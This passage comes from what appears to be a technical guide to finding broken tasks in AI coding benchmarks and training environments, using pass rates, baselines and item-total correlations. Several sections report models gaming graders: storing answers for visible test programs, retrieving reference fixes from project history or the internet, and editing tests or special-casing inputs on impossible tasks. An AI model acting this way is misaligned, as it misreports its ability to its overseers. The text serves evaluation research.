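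A zero pass rate is the strongest evidence of a flawed grader when the models solve nearly all the sound tasks of the same kind. It is weaker evidence on a benchmark meant to be very hard, such as Terminal-Bench 3, where most of the unsolved tasks passed every check that Lue Chee Lip and colleagues applied.

Careful construction makes broken tasks rarer, so a low pass rate is less likely to mean that a task is broken. *E2E-SWE* (Ding, Bi and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark in which a model must build an entire software project from a written specification. The engineers who wrote the tasks matched the specification to each check in the tests. Language models then reviewed each task and the failed attempts at it, and repaired the flaws they found. In a final review of 744 attempts by four models, a language model blamed the task for at least one failed test in 29 attempts. Only 16 of those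 attempts would have passed without the disputed tests. Some of these 29 judgments may be wrong, because the reviewing model can overlook a requirement that is spread across a long specification. A low pass rate on this benchmark therefore mostly means that the tasks are hard.

### Telling a hard task from an impossible one

The easiest next step is to run more attempts with a larger budget. Zhang and colleagues gave the small model 16 more attempts at the tasks it had never solved. Of the tasks it still didn't solve, 79% had a strict grader, compared with 34% of those it now solved at least once. A single pass therefore makes a strict grader less likely but doesn't rule it out, since an attempt can match the hidden detail by luck.

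A more direct test is to write a correct solution that differs from the reference solution only in the suspicious detail, and run the grader on it. Zhang and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol rate every check in the tests against the task description, without seeing any pass rates. Where either model suspected a check, both wrote alternative fixes and ran the tests on them. Of the 2,001 tasks with ratings, 1,091 (55%) had a check that rejected an alternative considered reasonable by the model that wrote it. Of the alternatives, 98% passed the tests of existing behavior, and 92% also passed every test of the new behavior that contained no suspicious check. So the rejections were mostly due to the disputed detail, not careless work.

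In 810 of the 1,091 tasks, the alternatives from both models failed the same test. The models wrote these alternatives specifically to differ in a detail they already suspected, so this result is weaker evidence than it seems. Whether an alternative is reasonable is also a matter of judgement. Two of the researchers checked a sample of 45 suspicious checks without knowing the audit's verdicts. They agreed that the description and code left the detail open in all 8 cases from never-solved tasks, but in only 25 of 37 cases from tasks the model sometimes solved. The audit may therefore overstate the flaws in tasks that models sometimes solve. Of 30 control checks that neither model suspected, one researcher thought 3 were unfair and the other thought 1 was.

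The tester can also add the missing requirement to the task description and run the models again. If the pass rate jumps, the models could already do the work. Adding one sentence to a task in Moto, a Python library, raised its passes from zero to seven in eight attempts. Across 154 repaired tasks, the small model gained an average of 2.1 passes in eight, while its average on 92 unchanged tasks stayed the same. These gains come only from successful repairs. Zhang and colleagues attempted 588 repairs and accepted 184, partly because a repair must not give away the solution. To guard against bad repairs, Dan and colleagues had an engineer work from the new text alone, without having seen the original task or the reference solution. They kept a repair only if that engineer's solution passed.

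Aggarwal and Hu changed the tests instead of the description, using a language model to loosen the tests of the flawed problems in SWE-bench Verified so that they would accept other reasonable fixes. The new tests still had to reject the unfixed code and accept both the reference solution and other patches that had passed before. Aggarwal and Hu then reran 2,186 patches that had failed only the tests of the new behavior, and 61% passed.

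Loosening any test lets more patches through, so Aggarwal and Hu also made the model loosen the tests of 79 problems that neither judge had faulted. Of the 417 patches that had failed the original tests, 29% passed the loosened ones. Most of these came from five problems, and in four of the five, the patches that Aggarwal and Hu inspected had fixed the reported case but missed a related one. Some of the 61% are probably incomplete fixes too. The gap between 29% and 61% is still large, but one of the judges was the model that loosened the tests, so the judging and the loosening were not independent.

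Anthropic recommends a reference solution for every task to prove that the task is solvable and the grader works. A second solution from a person or model that hasn't seen the first is a much better test, because strict graders like the one in the pylint task also accept their reference solution.

### Strict graders that some attempts get past

Many overly strict graders still pass some models. The top 30 submissions solved an average of 31% of the 117 problems that Aggarwal and Hu considered flawed. Sometimes a model passes because the unstated detail that the grader requires is the obvious choice, and sometimes because the model has memorized it. GPT-5.2 passed 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, apparently with help from its training data.

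Zhang and colleagues describe a task in pandas, a data-analysis library, in which the model must add a warning to a feature that is being phased out. The task description doesn't give the wording, but the test requires the exact sentence from the original project. In one group of eight training attempts, all added a warning. Two reproduced the sentence and passed, while four others failed only because they worded the warning differently. A pass rate of two in eight makes the task look moderately hard. GRPO gives a positive value to the two attempts that happened to match the sentence and a negative value to the rest.

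Dan and colleagues audited all of SWE-Bench Pro in two ways, and their results show how much a search through failed attempts can miss. A language model compared each task's description, tests and reference solution without running anything, and flagged 161 tasks. The search through the four setups' failures flagged 54, including 39 that the comparison had missed. The comparison flagged 146 tasks that the search had missed. Some of those had lax tests or descriptions that gave away the solution, which make a task easier and so don't cause failures. It is worth using both methods, since each flagged tasks that the other missed.

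Reflection discards a task if a strong model never succeeds within a set number of attempts. Applied to the small model's results on the 1,413 SWE-Gym tasks, a rule like this would remove about 82% of the flawed tasks and 29% of the sound ones. It catches a smaller share of the flawed tasks in a collection with few never-solved tasks. Zhang and colleagues drew a sample of 512 tasks in which only 15% were never solved, and the rule would remove 57 of the 142 tasks with strict graders, or 40%.

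The other 85 tasks, which the model sometimes solved, do more harm in training. They made up 17% of the sample and 19.5% of the groups that contributed to GRPO training. The 57 never-solved tasks contributed almost nothing because they almost never produced a group with both passes and fails.

To see whether this matters, Zhang and colleagues trained the small model on three versions of the data and tested it on SWE-bench Verified and the repaired SWE-Bench Pro. Training on the original sample raised the average score by 1.4 percentage points. Filtering out the never-solved tasks and replacing them with tasks that the model sometimes solved raised it by 0.9 points, and using audited tasks raised it by 3.9. Each figure is an average of only three training runs, and one unusually bad run explains the filter's low average. Without that run, the filter's gain would be 2.3 points, still less than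 the audit's.

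## When models pass too often: graders that accept wrong work and leaked answers

The formula for a strict grader assumed that the grader never accepts wrong work. Without that assumption, the pass rate has a second term:

pass rate = s × a + (1 − s) × b

As before, s is the share of attempts that solve the problem, and a is the share of those solutions that the grader accepts. We now add b, the share of all other attempts, including those that copied the answer, that the grader accepts. Suppose a model solves a task in 5% of its attempts, and the grader accepts every solution and one in five of the other attempts. The pass rate is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2, or 24%. A sound task that the model solves 24% of the time would have the same pass rate, so a filter that keeps tasks with pass rates between 2% and 70% would keep both.

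A pass rate is too high when it exceeds what honest work can explain, even if it is far below 100%. A tester needs a baseline to judge this.

### What to compare a pass rate with

The simplest comparison is with a script that does nothing, because a grader that checks only the end result may pass it. τ-bench tests AI agents on customer service for an airline and a shop. Its grader checks the company's database after the conversation and, on some tasks, looks for particular text in the agent's replies. In one task, a customer wants a refund for a cancelled flight, and the agent should refuse if the ticket is non-refundable. The database stays the same whether the agent refuses or says nothing.

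*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that an agent that stops immediately passes 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the shop tasks. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) found 5 such shop tasks out of 115, or about 4%. An agent that scores 50% on the airline tasks is only 12 points better than one that does nothing. Refusing a refund is a skill worth testing, so having the grader check the reply makes more sense than dropping these tasks.

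A tester can also compare a task with similar ones. If a weak model passes 20% of its attempts at bug fixes of about the same size in the same language, it would pass a typical one five times out of five only 0.03% of the time. Five passes don't prove that something is wrong, because some tasks are easier than they look, but they are a good reason to read the attempts.

Before adding a task to *HealthAgentBench* (2026), a set of 75 healthcare tasks, the developers ran several frontier agents on it and read the transcripts. If an agent had found a shortcut, such as a grading script left in its workspace, they redesigned the task. They also dropped any category in which every agent passed every task. In the other categories, they kept tasks that every agent passed, which seems sensible because any benchmark will have a few easy tasks.

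Another option is to make easy tasks harder. *IQuest-Q1* (2026), a report on an open coding model, describes running agents repeatedly on each training task and adding constraints to the tasks that turned out too easy. The developers also check tasks for leaked solutions, which matters because added constraints do little to make a task harder for a model that can read the answer.

The same comparison works for a whole benchmark. Poolside's *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* describes a training run whose SWE-Bench Pro score rose 20% over a weekend to about 64%, ahead of much bigger models. Scores on other benchmarks didn't jump, so Poolside suspected a hack. The model had been finding the reference solutions in the project history, which Poolside had left in the workspace.

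A surprisingly high score can also be genuine. Cursor, which makes a code editor, tested Claude Fable 5 on deliberately vague programming tasks, and the model did so well that the team suspected cheating. They read its reasoning on the hardest tasks and decided that it had solved them properly. This account comes from *Working at the frontier*, published by Anthropic, which makes the model, so it is weak evidence of the model's ability. But reading the attempts was the right response to the surprising score.

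The most informative comparison is with the best honest attempt, though someone has to read the attempts to know which are honest. In one of Zarov and colleagues' training environments, the task was to write a C compiler. One attempt stored the correct outputs for the visible test programs and looked them up when graded. It scored 1,247, against 289 for the best honest attempt. The grader was supposed to catch such lookups by running altered copies of the programs, but the changes were so superficial that the stored answers matched all 518 copies. When the team altered the programs more deeply, the lookup failed on 98.6% of them.

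Sometimes there is no honest solution to compare with. *Every Model Cheats* (2026) tested models on 23 tasks from computer-security competitions. On five of the tasks, every pass in the baseline condition came from cheating. Someone who saw only the pass rates would have concluded that those five tasks were hard but solvable.

### Many attempts with exactly the same score

Some graders give partial credit, for instance one point for each test case that a program handles correctly. If most of the cases have the same expected outcome, a program that always produces that outcome earns most of the points. Zarov and colleagues call this a constant-answer floor. They found related flaws in other scoring rules:

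| What the model had to build or do | Strategy that ignores the task | What the strategy earned | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| A graphics driver | Reject every program | About 0.6 | 0.37 for the best honest driver |
| An interpreter for WebAssembly, a code format for web browsers | Report an error every time | 28.74 | About 38 for the best honest interpreter |
| A checker for cryptographic data | Toss a coin for each case | About 12,200 (simulated) | 1,500 for a partial reference implementation |
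| A planner for chemical syntheses | Name the product as its own ingredient | 0.67 | 0.37 to 0.59 on average for honest wrong answers |

In the WebAssembly environment, 53 of 225 sessions ended at exactly 28.74. Genuine attempts have different bugs and so get different scores, so a large cluster at one score is suspicious. If the models in a panel found the trick as often as the model in training did, fifteen attempts would have a 90% chance of including at least two at that score. Models that aren't training on the task will probably find it less often, so the tester should also run the constant answer directly.

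A high floor, meaning a high score for a constant answer, becomes a bigger problem in training. If most honest attempts score below the floor, attempts that give the constant answer score above their group's average under GRPO, so the model learns to give that answer instead of attempting the task.

Most of the team's fixes use *chance-corrected* credit, which gives an average of zero to any strategy that ignores the question. When the program has to accept valid inputs and reject invalid ones, a suitable measure is Youden's J:

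J = share of valid cases accepted + share of invalid cases rejected − 1

A strategy that ignores the input accepts the same share x of valid and invalid cases. It therefore rejects 1 − x of the invalid ones, so J = x + (1 − x) − 1 = 0 for any x.

Suppose a test set has 7 valid programs and 93 invalid ones. An honest but imperfect solution accepts 5 of the valid programs and rejects 83 of the invalid ones. The table compares it with two strategies that ignore the programs, under three scoring methods. The third column multiplies the share of valid programs accepted and the share of invalid programs rejected instead of adding them, as the grader in the cryptography environment did.

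| Strategy | Share of all cases correct | Product of the two shares | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject everything | 93% | 0 | 0 |
| Toss a coin (average result) | 50% | 0.25 | 0 |
| Honest, imperfect solution | 88% | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Perfect solution | 100% | 1 | 1 |

If the grader counts correct cases, rejecting everything scores higher than the honest solution. If it uses the product, rejecting everything scores zero, but tossing a coin still earns a quarter of the full score. Only J gives both strategies zero and the honest solution most of the credit.

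A coin-tosser's J is zero only on average. With 7 valid cases, it is often 0.2 above or below zero. If the grader rounds negative values up to zero, the coin-tosser scores about 0.08 on average. Zarov and colleagues also added permanent tests to check that stub programs, such as one that always fails and one that prints nothing, score about zero.

Correcting for chance does not penalize copied answers, because a program that answers every case correctly has a J of 1 even if it copied the answers.

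### Passes that depend on reaching the answer

If a workspace leaks the solution, the attempts that find it pass much more often than the rest. Zarov and colleagues saw this in OpenSWE, a collection of bug-fixing tasks. They had removed the later project history from the workspaces, but in one audit, 24 of 66 sessions fetched the project or its fix from the internet. Those sessions scored 0.58 on average, and the others scored 0.05.

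The average over all 66 sessions was about 0.24, which looks like the result of a hard but useful task. The leak becomes obvious only when the attempts are sorted by behavior. In another collection, SWE-rebench V2, 11 of the 19 perfect scores came from fetching material from the internet.

The comparison between the two groups isn't an experiment, because the model chose when to look for the fix and may have done so more often on some tasks than on others. A better test is to block access to the fix and run the models again, as Jain did for SWE-bench Pro in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*. An auditing agent found that in 63% of its successful attempts, Claude Opus 4.8 Max had retrieved the fix rather than working it out. When Jain's team sealed the project history and restricted internet access, the model's score dropped sharply. Part of the drop may be because the internet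 restrictions also cut off documentation that a programmer would normally use.

A leak doesn't help every model equally, because some models don't look for it. SWE-bench Pro's workspaces contained the full project history, including the reference solution. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports that Datacurve audited attempts at the benchmark and found that most models ignored it. But Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 each read the answer in more than 12% of the attempts that Datacurve reviewed. That figure isn't comparable with Jain's 63%, which is a share of passes rather than of all reviewed attempts. If the models that look for answers are also the panel's strongest, the pass rate will rise with strength as expected, and the profile will look healthy. This is another reason to choose models from more than one developer.

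Leaked answers may help explain the best score on SWE-bench Pro's public tasks, which rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Engineers hired by OpenAI judged that about a quarter of the tasks had faults that make an honest pass harder, such as overly strict tests. To score above about 75%, a model would have to pass some of these faulty tasks. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which publishes model rankings, had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the project histories.

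NIST, the US standards institute, calls this *solution contamination*. Its definition covers any information beyond what the evaluation's designers intended and what would be available in the real setting they are imitating. So looking up a library's documentation is usually fine, but reading the bug's later fix is not, because nobody repairing a new bug could do that.

Closing one route to leaked answers often isn't enough. In OpenSWE, the model started using the internet only after the team had removed the project history. The team therefore kept auditing throughout training, checking 10,000 to 100,000 sessions every one to three days. They recorded each session's commands, outputs, errors and score, then looked for clusters of identical scores and for commands that reached outside the task. For the three best sessions in each environment, they also rebuilt the submitted work and checked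 what it did.

Over the run, the team merged 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories. Many of these fixed crashes or lost sessions, so 305 is not a count of hacks. Sixteen environments gave credit for a constant answer, and 14 had solutions that the model could recover from the workspace or the internet. The team first discovered many kinds of flaw by reading attempts rather than by reviewing the code. A small panel of reference models makes far fewer attempts, so it will miss more flaws.

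### Passes that behave differently

A lax test can pass both correct programs and wrong ones, like the Django patch that worked only for the file names in the test. A tester can expose this flaw by running all the passing solutions on new inputs, such as other file names, and comparing the results. If two solutions disagree and the task description makes clear which is right, the grader has accepted a wrong one. If the description leaves the point open, the disagreement doesn't show that either solution is wrong.

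Lax tests also tend to narrow the gap in pass rates between strong and weak models. Suppose a strong model fixes a bug completely in 60% of its attempts and partly in 20%, while a weak model does so in 10% and 60%. A sound grader gives pass rates of 60% and 10%, but one that accepts partial fixes gives 80% and 70%. A rule that removes only tasks where the weaker model scores higher would keep this one, but the small gap is a warning sign of a lax grader, especially if the same two models are far apart on similar tasks.

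A pass can look suspicious even when the patch is correct. *AGENTLENS* (Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,136 passing attempts by eight models on 47 SWE-bench Verified tasks and classed 10.7% as "lucky passes", in which the model repeated failed edits, skipped testing or worked in a confused order. The share ranged from 0.5% to 23.2% across models. The label is based on the model's process, including how closely it resembles other successful attempts at the same task. It can therefore help a tester decide which passes to read first, but it doesn't show that the tests are lax.

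Attempts by models told to cheat can also reveal a lax grader, and the record of Terminal-Bench 3 contains 4,668 such attempts. Among the 125 tasks that no model had passed honestly, Lue Chee Lip and colleagues found 4 in which bypassing the grader was the only demonstrated way to pass. They counted a bypass only if something the attempt left behind defeated the intended check when the grader ran. A suspicious gap between the scores of cheating and honest attempts was not enough. With a looser standard, they would probably have found more.

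### Passes that need inside knowledge

Contamination is harder to detect than a leak because the model may do nothing unusual during the attempt. On a sound task, a remembered fix and an original one can look the same. The difference is easier to see when a strict grader tests for a detail that nobody could work out from the description, because a model that supplies it has either guessed well or seen it before.

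GPT-5.2 may have passed the 31 near-impossible problems in SWE-bench Verified by using information missing from their descriptions. In one Django problem that OpenAI describes, the tests require a new parameter named `edit_only`, which the description doesn't explicitly ask for. The model's reasoning described the parameter as "maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2" of Django and identified the project as a development version of 4.1, and the model then added the parameter. OpenAI concluded that the model had information from the release notes, and Django did introduce the parameter in version 4.1. The model may have learned this from Django's public documentation rather than from the benchmark, but the effect on the score is the same.

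To see how common this was, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every problem in the benchmark. GPT-5 had the reference solutions and could change its approach over 15 turns. Each model reproduced the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems. Given only a problem's identifier, Gemini 3 Flash produced the new rule for valid usernames and the line numbers of the change. Because GPT-5 might have accidentally revealed answers in its questions, OpenAI had a second model check the strongest cases for this and then reviewed them by hand.

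The benchmark's top scores are hard to explain without some help from memorized or leaked answers. OpenAI found flaws in about 82 of the 500 problems that, in its view, make them extremely difficult or impossible to solve. On 1 September 2026, Claude Opus 5 ranked first on Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* leaderboard with 97%, or about 15 failures. Even if all 15 were flawed problems, the model still passed about 67 of the 82. Some of these passes are probably good guesses at an unstated detail. The rest could come from memory or from a leak in the workspace, and the score alone doesn't distinguish between them.

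Newer models are usually both stronger and trained on more recent data, so contamination can also produce a profile that rises with strength.

Memory can also help with tasks about past events. Zarov and colleagues trained their model to bet on historical cricket matches. It won 61.8% of its bets, while the betting market's well-calibrated odds implied 57.5%. The team considers this consistent with the model having read the results during its original training, though luck could explain the gap if the model placed only a few hundred bets. In a similar environment about insuring against storms, they altered the historical records so that the model couldn't recognise the seasons.

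### Tasks that nobody should pass

If no honest solution exists, s is zero and the pass rate equals b. A tester can create this situation by making an impossible version of a task, then count how often models pass it.

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) made impossible versions of tasks from two coding benchmarks for *ImpossibleBench*. One task asks for a function that counts the whole numbers in a range that are divisible by a given number and have as many even digits as odd ones. Between 10 and 20, two multiples of 3 qualify, 12 and 18. In the impossible version, one test expects a count of 3, so every correct program fails it. In a second type of impossible version, the tests contradict each other, for example by expecting the same call to return both 4 and 5.

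A language model made the changes, and some didn't work, so for the tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the researchers kept only the versions where both the original fix and an empty patch failed the new tests. This removed 8.8% of the versions with one changed answer and 3.4% of those with a contradiction.

The models could see and edit the tests, but they were instructed to follow the description, leave the tests alone and stop if a test was wrong. GPT-5 still passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with one changed answer and 54% of those with a contradiction. On the short programming problems, it passed only 2.9% of the tasks with one changed answer. It sometimes edited the tests or wrote code that treated the test inputs as special cases.

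These rates depend heavily on the setup. GPT-5 passed 92% of the short problems with contradictory tests under a looser prompt, but only 1% under the strictest prompt. Hiding the tests cut the pass rate on the impossible SWE-bench tasks to nearly zero, but it also made the models worse at the ordinary versions. Letting the models stop and ask for a human cut GPT-5's rate on the contradictory SWE-bench tasks from 54% to 9%. A tester should therefore run impossible versions with the same prompt, tools and access to tests as the real tasks.

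Zhong and colleagues also found that more capable models generally passed more of the impossible tasks, although the newer Claude models passed fewer than Claude Sonnet 3.7. The pass rate on an impossible task can therefore rise with model capability, as it does on a sound task. The pass rate on an impossible version also doesn't show how many passes on the real task were hacks, because a model that can solve the real task has less reason to cheat. The researchers found that models cheated more on the impossible versions of easy tasks than on those of hard ones, and the easy tasks are the ones whose original versions they could most often have solved honestly.

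Impossible versions can help distinguish a leak from contamination. A model that remembers the original fix will fail the changed test, because that fix gives the original answer. If a model passes the changed test when the tests are supposed to be hidden, it has probably reached the tests or interfered with the grader. Zhong and colleagues saw a few such passes from models that had written unusually flexible code, so the tester should read the attempt before concluding that the workspace is at fault.

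Later studies have refined the method. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) gave models 20 coding tasks, each with five tests, one of which contradicted the task description. The researchers counted an attempt as cheating if it edited the tests or if its program passed the contradictory test after they had restored the original test file. Running the restored tests alone would have missed an attempt that edited the tests but whose program still followed the description. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) ran 20,111 agents on problems from ImpossibleBench and told them to write ABORT and explain if they couldn't complete the task as specified. An honest agent could do that or submit a correct program that failed the faulty test.

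Impossible versions of tasks can have broken test files. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) found that 54 of the 348 SWE-bench tasks with one changed answer, and 66 of the 348 with a contradiction, had a damaged test file, such as one that failed to compile. The earlier quality check couldn't catch this, because both the original fix and an empty patch fail a damaged test file. A program that special-cases the test inputs fails too, so damaged versions can make models look more honest than they are. It would help to write a cheating solution for each impossible version and confirm that it passes.

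Some ordinary tasks are accidentally impossible, so any pass on them is suspect. *SpecGuard* (2026) tries to find such tasks by proving, before any model runs, that no program can satisfy both the task's intent and its tests. In its experiments, language-model judges were much worse at telling in advance that a task was broken than judges in other research were at recognising a hack in a finished attempt.

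## When weaker models beat stronger ones: comparing each task with the overall ranking

A strict grader lowers pass rates and a lax one raises them, but some faults mainly change which models pass. With two reference models, a tester can see this by comparing their pass rates. With many models, the tester can calculate each task's *item-total correlation*, which is the correlation between passing that task and scoring well on all the others. ("Item" is the testing term for a question.) It runs from −1 to 1. On a sound task it should be positive, because models that do well on the other tasks should be more likely to pass. A negative value means they are less likely to pass than models that do badly on the other tasks.

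### A small example

In this invented table, six models each try four tasks once, and a 1 means a pass. Task D is inverted because the two weakest models pass it and the two strongest fail.

| Model | Task A | Task B | Task C | Task D | Score on A, B and C | Score on all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
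| 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

When every result is a pass or a fail, the correlation is

r = (P − F) / s × √(q(1 − q))

where P is the average score of the models that pass the task, F is the average score of those that fail it, s is the standard deviation of all the scores, and q is the share of models that pass. Models 1, 2 and 4 pass task D, and their average score on the other three tasks is 1. Models 3, 5 and 6 fail it, and their average is 2. The standard deviation is 0.957, so r = (1 − 2) / 0.957 × 0.5 = −0.52.

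The score has to leave out the task itself. If it covers all four tasks, every model that passes D gets an extra point for doing so. Both groups then average 2, the correlation is zero, and the inversion disappears. The same thing flatters the sound tasks:

| Task | Correlation with the other tasks | Correlation with a total that includes the task | Correlation with the other tasks after removing D |
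|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.11 | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| B | 0.33 | 0.82 | 0.58 |
| C | 0.11 | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| D | −0.52 | 0.00 | |

This matters less in a large collection. A task unrelated to the others would correlate at about 0.5 with a total over four such tasks, but only about 0.03 with a total over 1,000.

The last column also shows that Task D makes the sound tasks A, B and C look worse than they are, because the score they are compared with includes D. *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (Hardy, Gilbert and Domingue, 2026) recommends reviewing the most suspicious questions, fixing or removing the bad ones, scoring the models again and repeating the process.

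Six models are far too few to show that task D is flawed. There are 20 ways for three of the six to pass it, and 5 of those give a correlation of −0.52 or lower. If passing D had nothing to do with ability, a correlation this low would still occur a quarter of the time.

### Why a sound task should not correlate negatively

Intuitively, good models should do better on good questions. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the Stanford AI Lab post, derives this from the way people already use benchmarks.

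The argument starts from the practice of reporting one total score per model. If that total captures everything the results show about a model's ability, it can't matter which questions the model passed. Suppose two models have identical results, except that the first passed question 1 and failed question 2, while the second did the opposite. Their totals are equal, so under this assumption the two sets of results must be equally good evidence of high ability.

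If success on one question is independent of success on another for models of equal ability, this is possible only when the odds on the two questions always keep the same ratio. (The odds are the chance of passing divided by the chance of failing.) If a weak model has odds of 3 to 1 on question 1 and 1 to 1 on question 2, a strong model with odds of 30 to 1 on question 1 must have odds of 10 to 1 on question 2. Its chances are 97% and 91%, against 75% and 50% for the weak model. No question can become harder as another becomes easier, so the chance of passing every question rises with the same underlying ability. This is the Rasch model, the simplest model in item response theory:

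chance of passing = 1 / (1 + e^(z − θ))

where θ is the model's ability and z is the question's difficulty.

Two such questions can't correlate negatively. Suppose half the models are weak and pass each question 20% of the time, while the other half are strong and pass each 80% of the time. Each question has an overall pass rate of 50%, so if the results were unrelated, a model would pass both 25% of the time. Instead it passes both 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 34% of the time, because a model that passes one question is probably strong and so likely to pass the other. If the second question is inverted, so that weak models pass it 80% of the time and strong ones 20%, a model passes both only 16% of the time, which is below 25%, so the correlation is negative.

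If a question's correlation with each of the others is positive or zero, its correlation with their total can't be negative. A clearly negative correlation therefore means that the question is bad or that one of the assumptions is wrong.

The 34% calculation assumes only that each model has a single ability, that the chance of passing never falls as ability rises, and that results are independent among models of equal ability. This is weaker than the starting assumption that a benchmark total captures everything about a model, which few people would claim. The result also holds without the Rasch model's further requirement that all questions separate weak from strong models equally sharply.

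A more serious difficulty arises when a benchmark tests more than one ability. In an approximation that Truong and colleagues work out for this case, the correlations still shouldn't be negative if models that are good at one skill tend to be good at the others and more skill never hurts. They can be negative if the skills trade off against each other. For example, if some models specialise in mathematics and the others in writing, a sound mathematics question could easily have a negative correlation with the total on a benchmark made up mostly of writing questions. Hardy and colleagues suggest computing the statistics separately for each topic when a benchmark covers very different skills.

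### Three signals on real benchmarks

Truong and colleagues compute three signals for each question from a table with one row per model and one column per question. One is the item-total correlation. Their version includes the question in its own total, which makes little difference with hundreds of questions. The other two compare the question with each of the others.

The first of these is the *tetrachoric correlation*, which corrects for a limit on ordinary correlations between pass-or-fail results. Suppose 90% of models pass one question, 10% pass another, and every model that passes the hard one also passes the easy one. The results agree as closely as those pass rates allow, but the ordinary correlation is only 0.11 because the rates are so different. The tetrachoric correlation assumes that each question has an underlying scale on which models follow a bell curve, and that every model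 above some point on the scale passes. It then estimates the correlation between the two scales. A question's signal is the average of its tetrachoric correlations with all the other questions. The estimates become unstable when one combination of results never occurs, as in this example, where no model passes the hard question and fails the easy one.

The second is the *scalability coefficient*, which adds up how strongly the question varies with all the others and divides by the amount that chance would produce. One of its known weaknesses is that it is less sensitive to questions on which stronger models do worse, which are the ones that matter most here.

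The researchers first tested the signals on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, using answers from 90 models to 997 questions. An earlier revision of the benchmark had identified 88 of these questions as invalid. The researchers sorted the questions from most to least suspicious and counted how many of the 88 a reviewer would find while working down the list. All three signals beat two simpler measures, the variance in the models' results and Fleiss' kappa, a standard measure of agreement. Both measure how much the models disagree, so they don't distinguish a question that only the stronger half passes from one that only the weaker half passes.

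The signals found many bad questions near the top of the list and far fewer further down. Each signal missed some that another one caught. Flagging a question only when all three signals agreed gave the best results near the top of the list, but it missed more bad questions overall than flagging a question when any one signal picked it out.

The 88 known cases include only ambiguous questions and wrong answer keys. If the signals ranked a question as suspicious because its grader mishandled correct answers, the test would count that as a false alarm, so it probably understates how well the signals work. An expert reviewed the questions the signals flagged and found 16 bad ones that the earlier revision had missed.

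Truong and colleagues then applied the tetrachoric correlation to nine benchmarks, covering mathematics, medicine, safety, Thai examinations and general knowledge. Reviewers, including two licensed medical professionals and a native Thai speaker, read the 50 most suspicious questions from each. In the benchmark with the most flawed questions, 42 of the 50 (84%) had a substantive flaw. Stanford HAI's news article *Squashing 'Fantastic Bugs'* (2025) gives 84% as the result across all nine benchmarks, but it is the highest of the nine results, so the rate for a typical benchmark is probably lower.

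Some variation between benchmarks comes from the method itself, which picks 50 questions from each. Fifty is less than 1% of the 5,693 questions in AIR-Bench, a safety benchmark, but 20% of the 252 in the clinical-knowledge part of MMLU. If only 30 of those 252 were bad, even a perfect signal would score 60%, because at most 30 of its 50 picks could be bad.

The share of bad questions on the list should also be compared with the share a reviewer would find by reading questions at random. In a separate check of the first 100 GSM8K questions, people judged about 30 invalid, 28 of them because of the grader. If the rest of the benchmark is similar, 50 randomly chosen questions would include about 15 bad ones. A 50-question list with 20 bad ones would therefore be only slightly better than chance on GSM8K, but much better than chance on a benchmark where 5% of questions are bad.

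OpenAI's o1 was tested as a first reviewer on the same 100 questions. It saw each question with its answer key and several graded answers, and 98% of the questions it called invalid were invalid. A first review by a model is most useful for grading faults, which a reviewer can find only by reading the models' answers.

Hardy and colleagues, two of whom also worked on *Fantastic Bugs*, compared many such statistics using the same kind of data. They scored each statistic by the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen bad question as more suspicious than a randomly chosen good one. Random sorting would score 0.5.

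| Statistic | MMLU high-school mathematics | GSM8K | Five MMLU subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average chance of passing both this question and another | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Item-total correlation, leaving out the question itself | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Scalability coefficient | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Average tetrachoric correlation | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Average ordinary correlation with each other question | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
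| Hardy and colleagues' own statistic | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.86 |

The statistic in the first row depends heavily on how many models pass the question, so it shows roughly how useful overall pass rates are on their own. Knowing which models pass helps a good deal on all three benchmarks. Which correlation is used matters only for high-school mathematics. The last statistic measures how well a rising curve through the results on one question predicts the results on another.

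Even with a score of 0.87, reviewers would have to read many good questions to find the bad ones. GSM8K has roughly 900 good questions, and on average about 115 of them would rank above a given bad one. The scores for the five MMLU subjects are probably too high, because their labels come from the *Fantastic Bugs* review, in which reviewers read only the 50 questions with the most suspicious tetrachoric correlations. Any bad questions among the other 515 would count as good, which would make statistics similar to the tetrachoric correlation look better than they are.

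All of these methods rely on most questions being sound. In an earlier draft of *Fantastic Bugs*, Truong and colleagues simulated 100 models and 200 questions, about half of them inverted. The tetrachoric correlation and the scalability coefficient did no better than chance at finding the inverted questions, probably because each question's positive and negative correlations with the others cancelled out. Only an item response model, which estimates how sharply each question separates weak from strong models, found them. A real collection is unlikely to be that bad, but hundreds of tasks can share one faulty grading script. Models that happen to suit the script then pass all of those tasks, so the tasks' results correlate with one another and can make the sound tasks look suspicious.

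A similar problem may already distort rankings. On GSM8K, DeepSeek-R1 ranked third from the bottom before the earlier revision and second from the top after it. A ranking that placed it near the bottom would be a poor standard for judging the remaining questions. This is another reason to rank the models on tasks other than those being tested.

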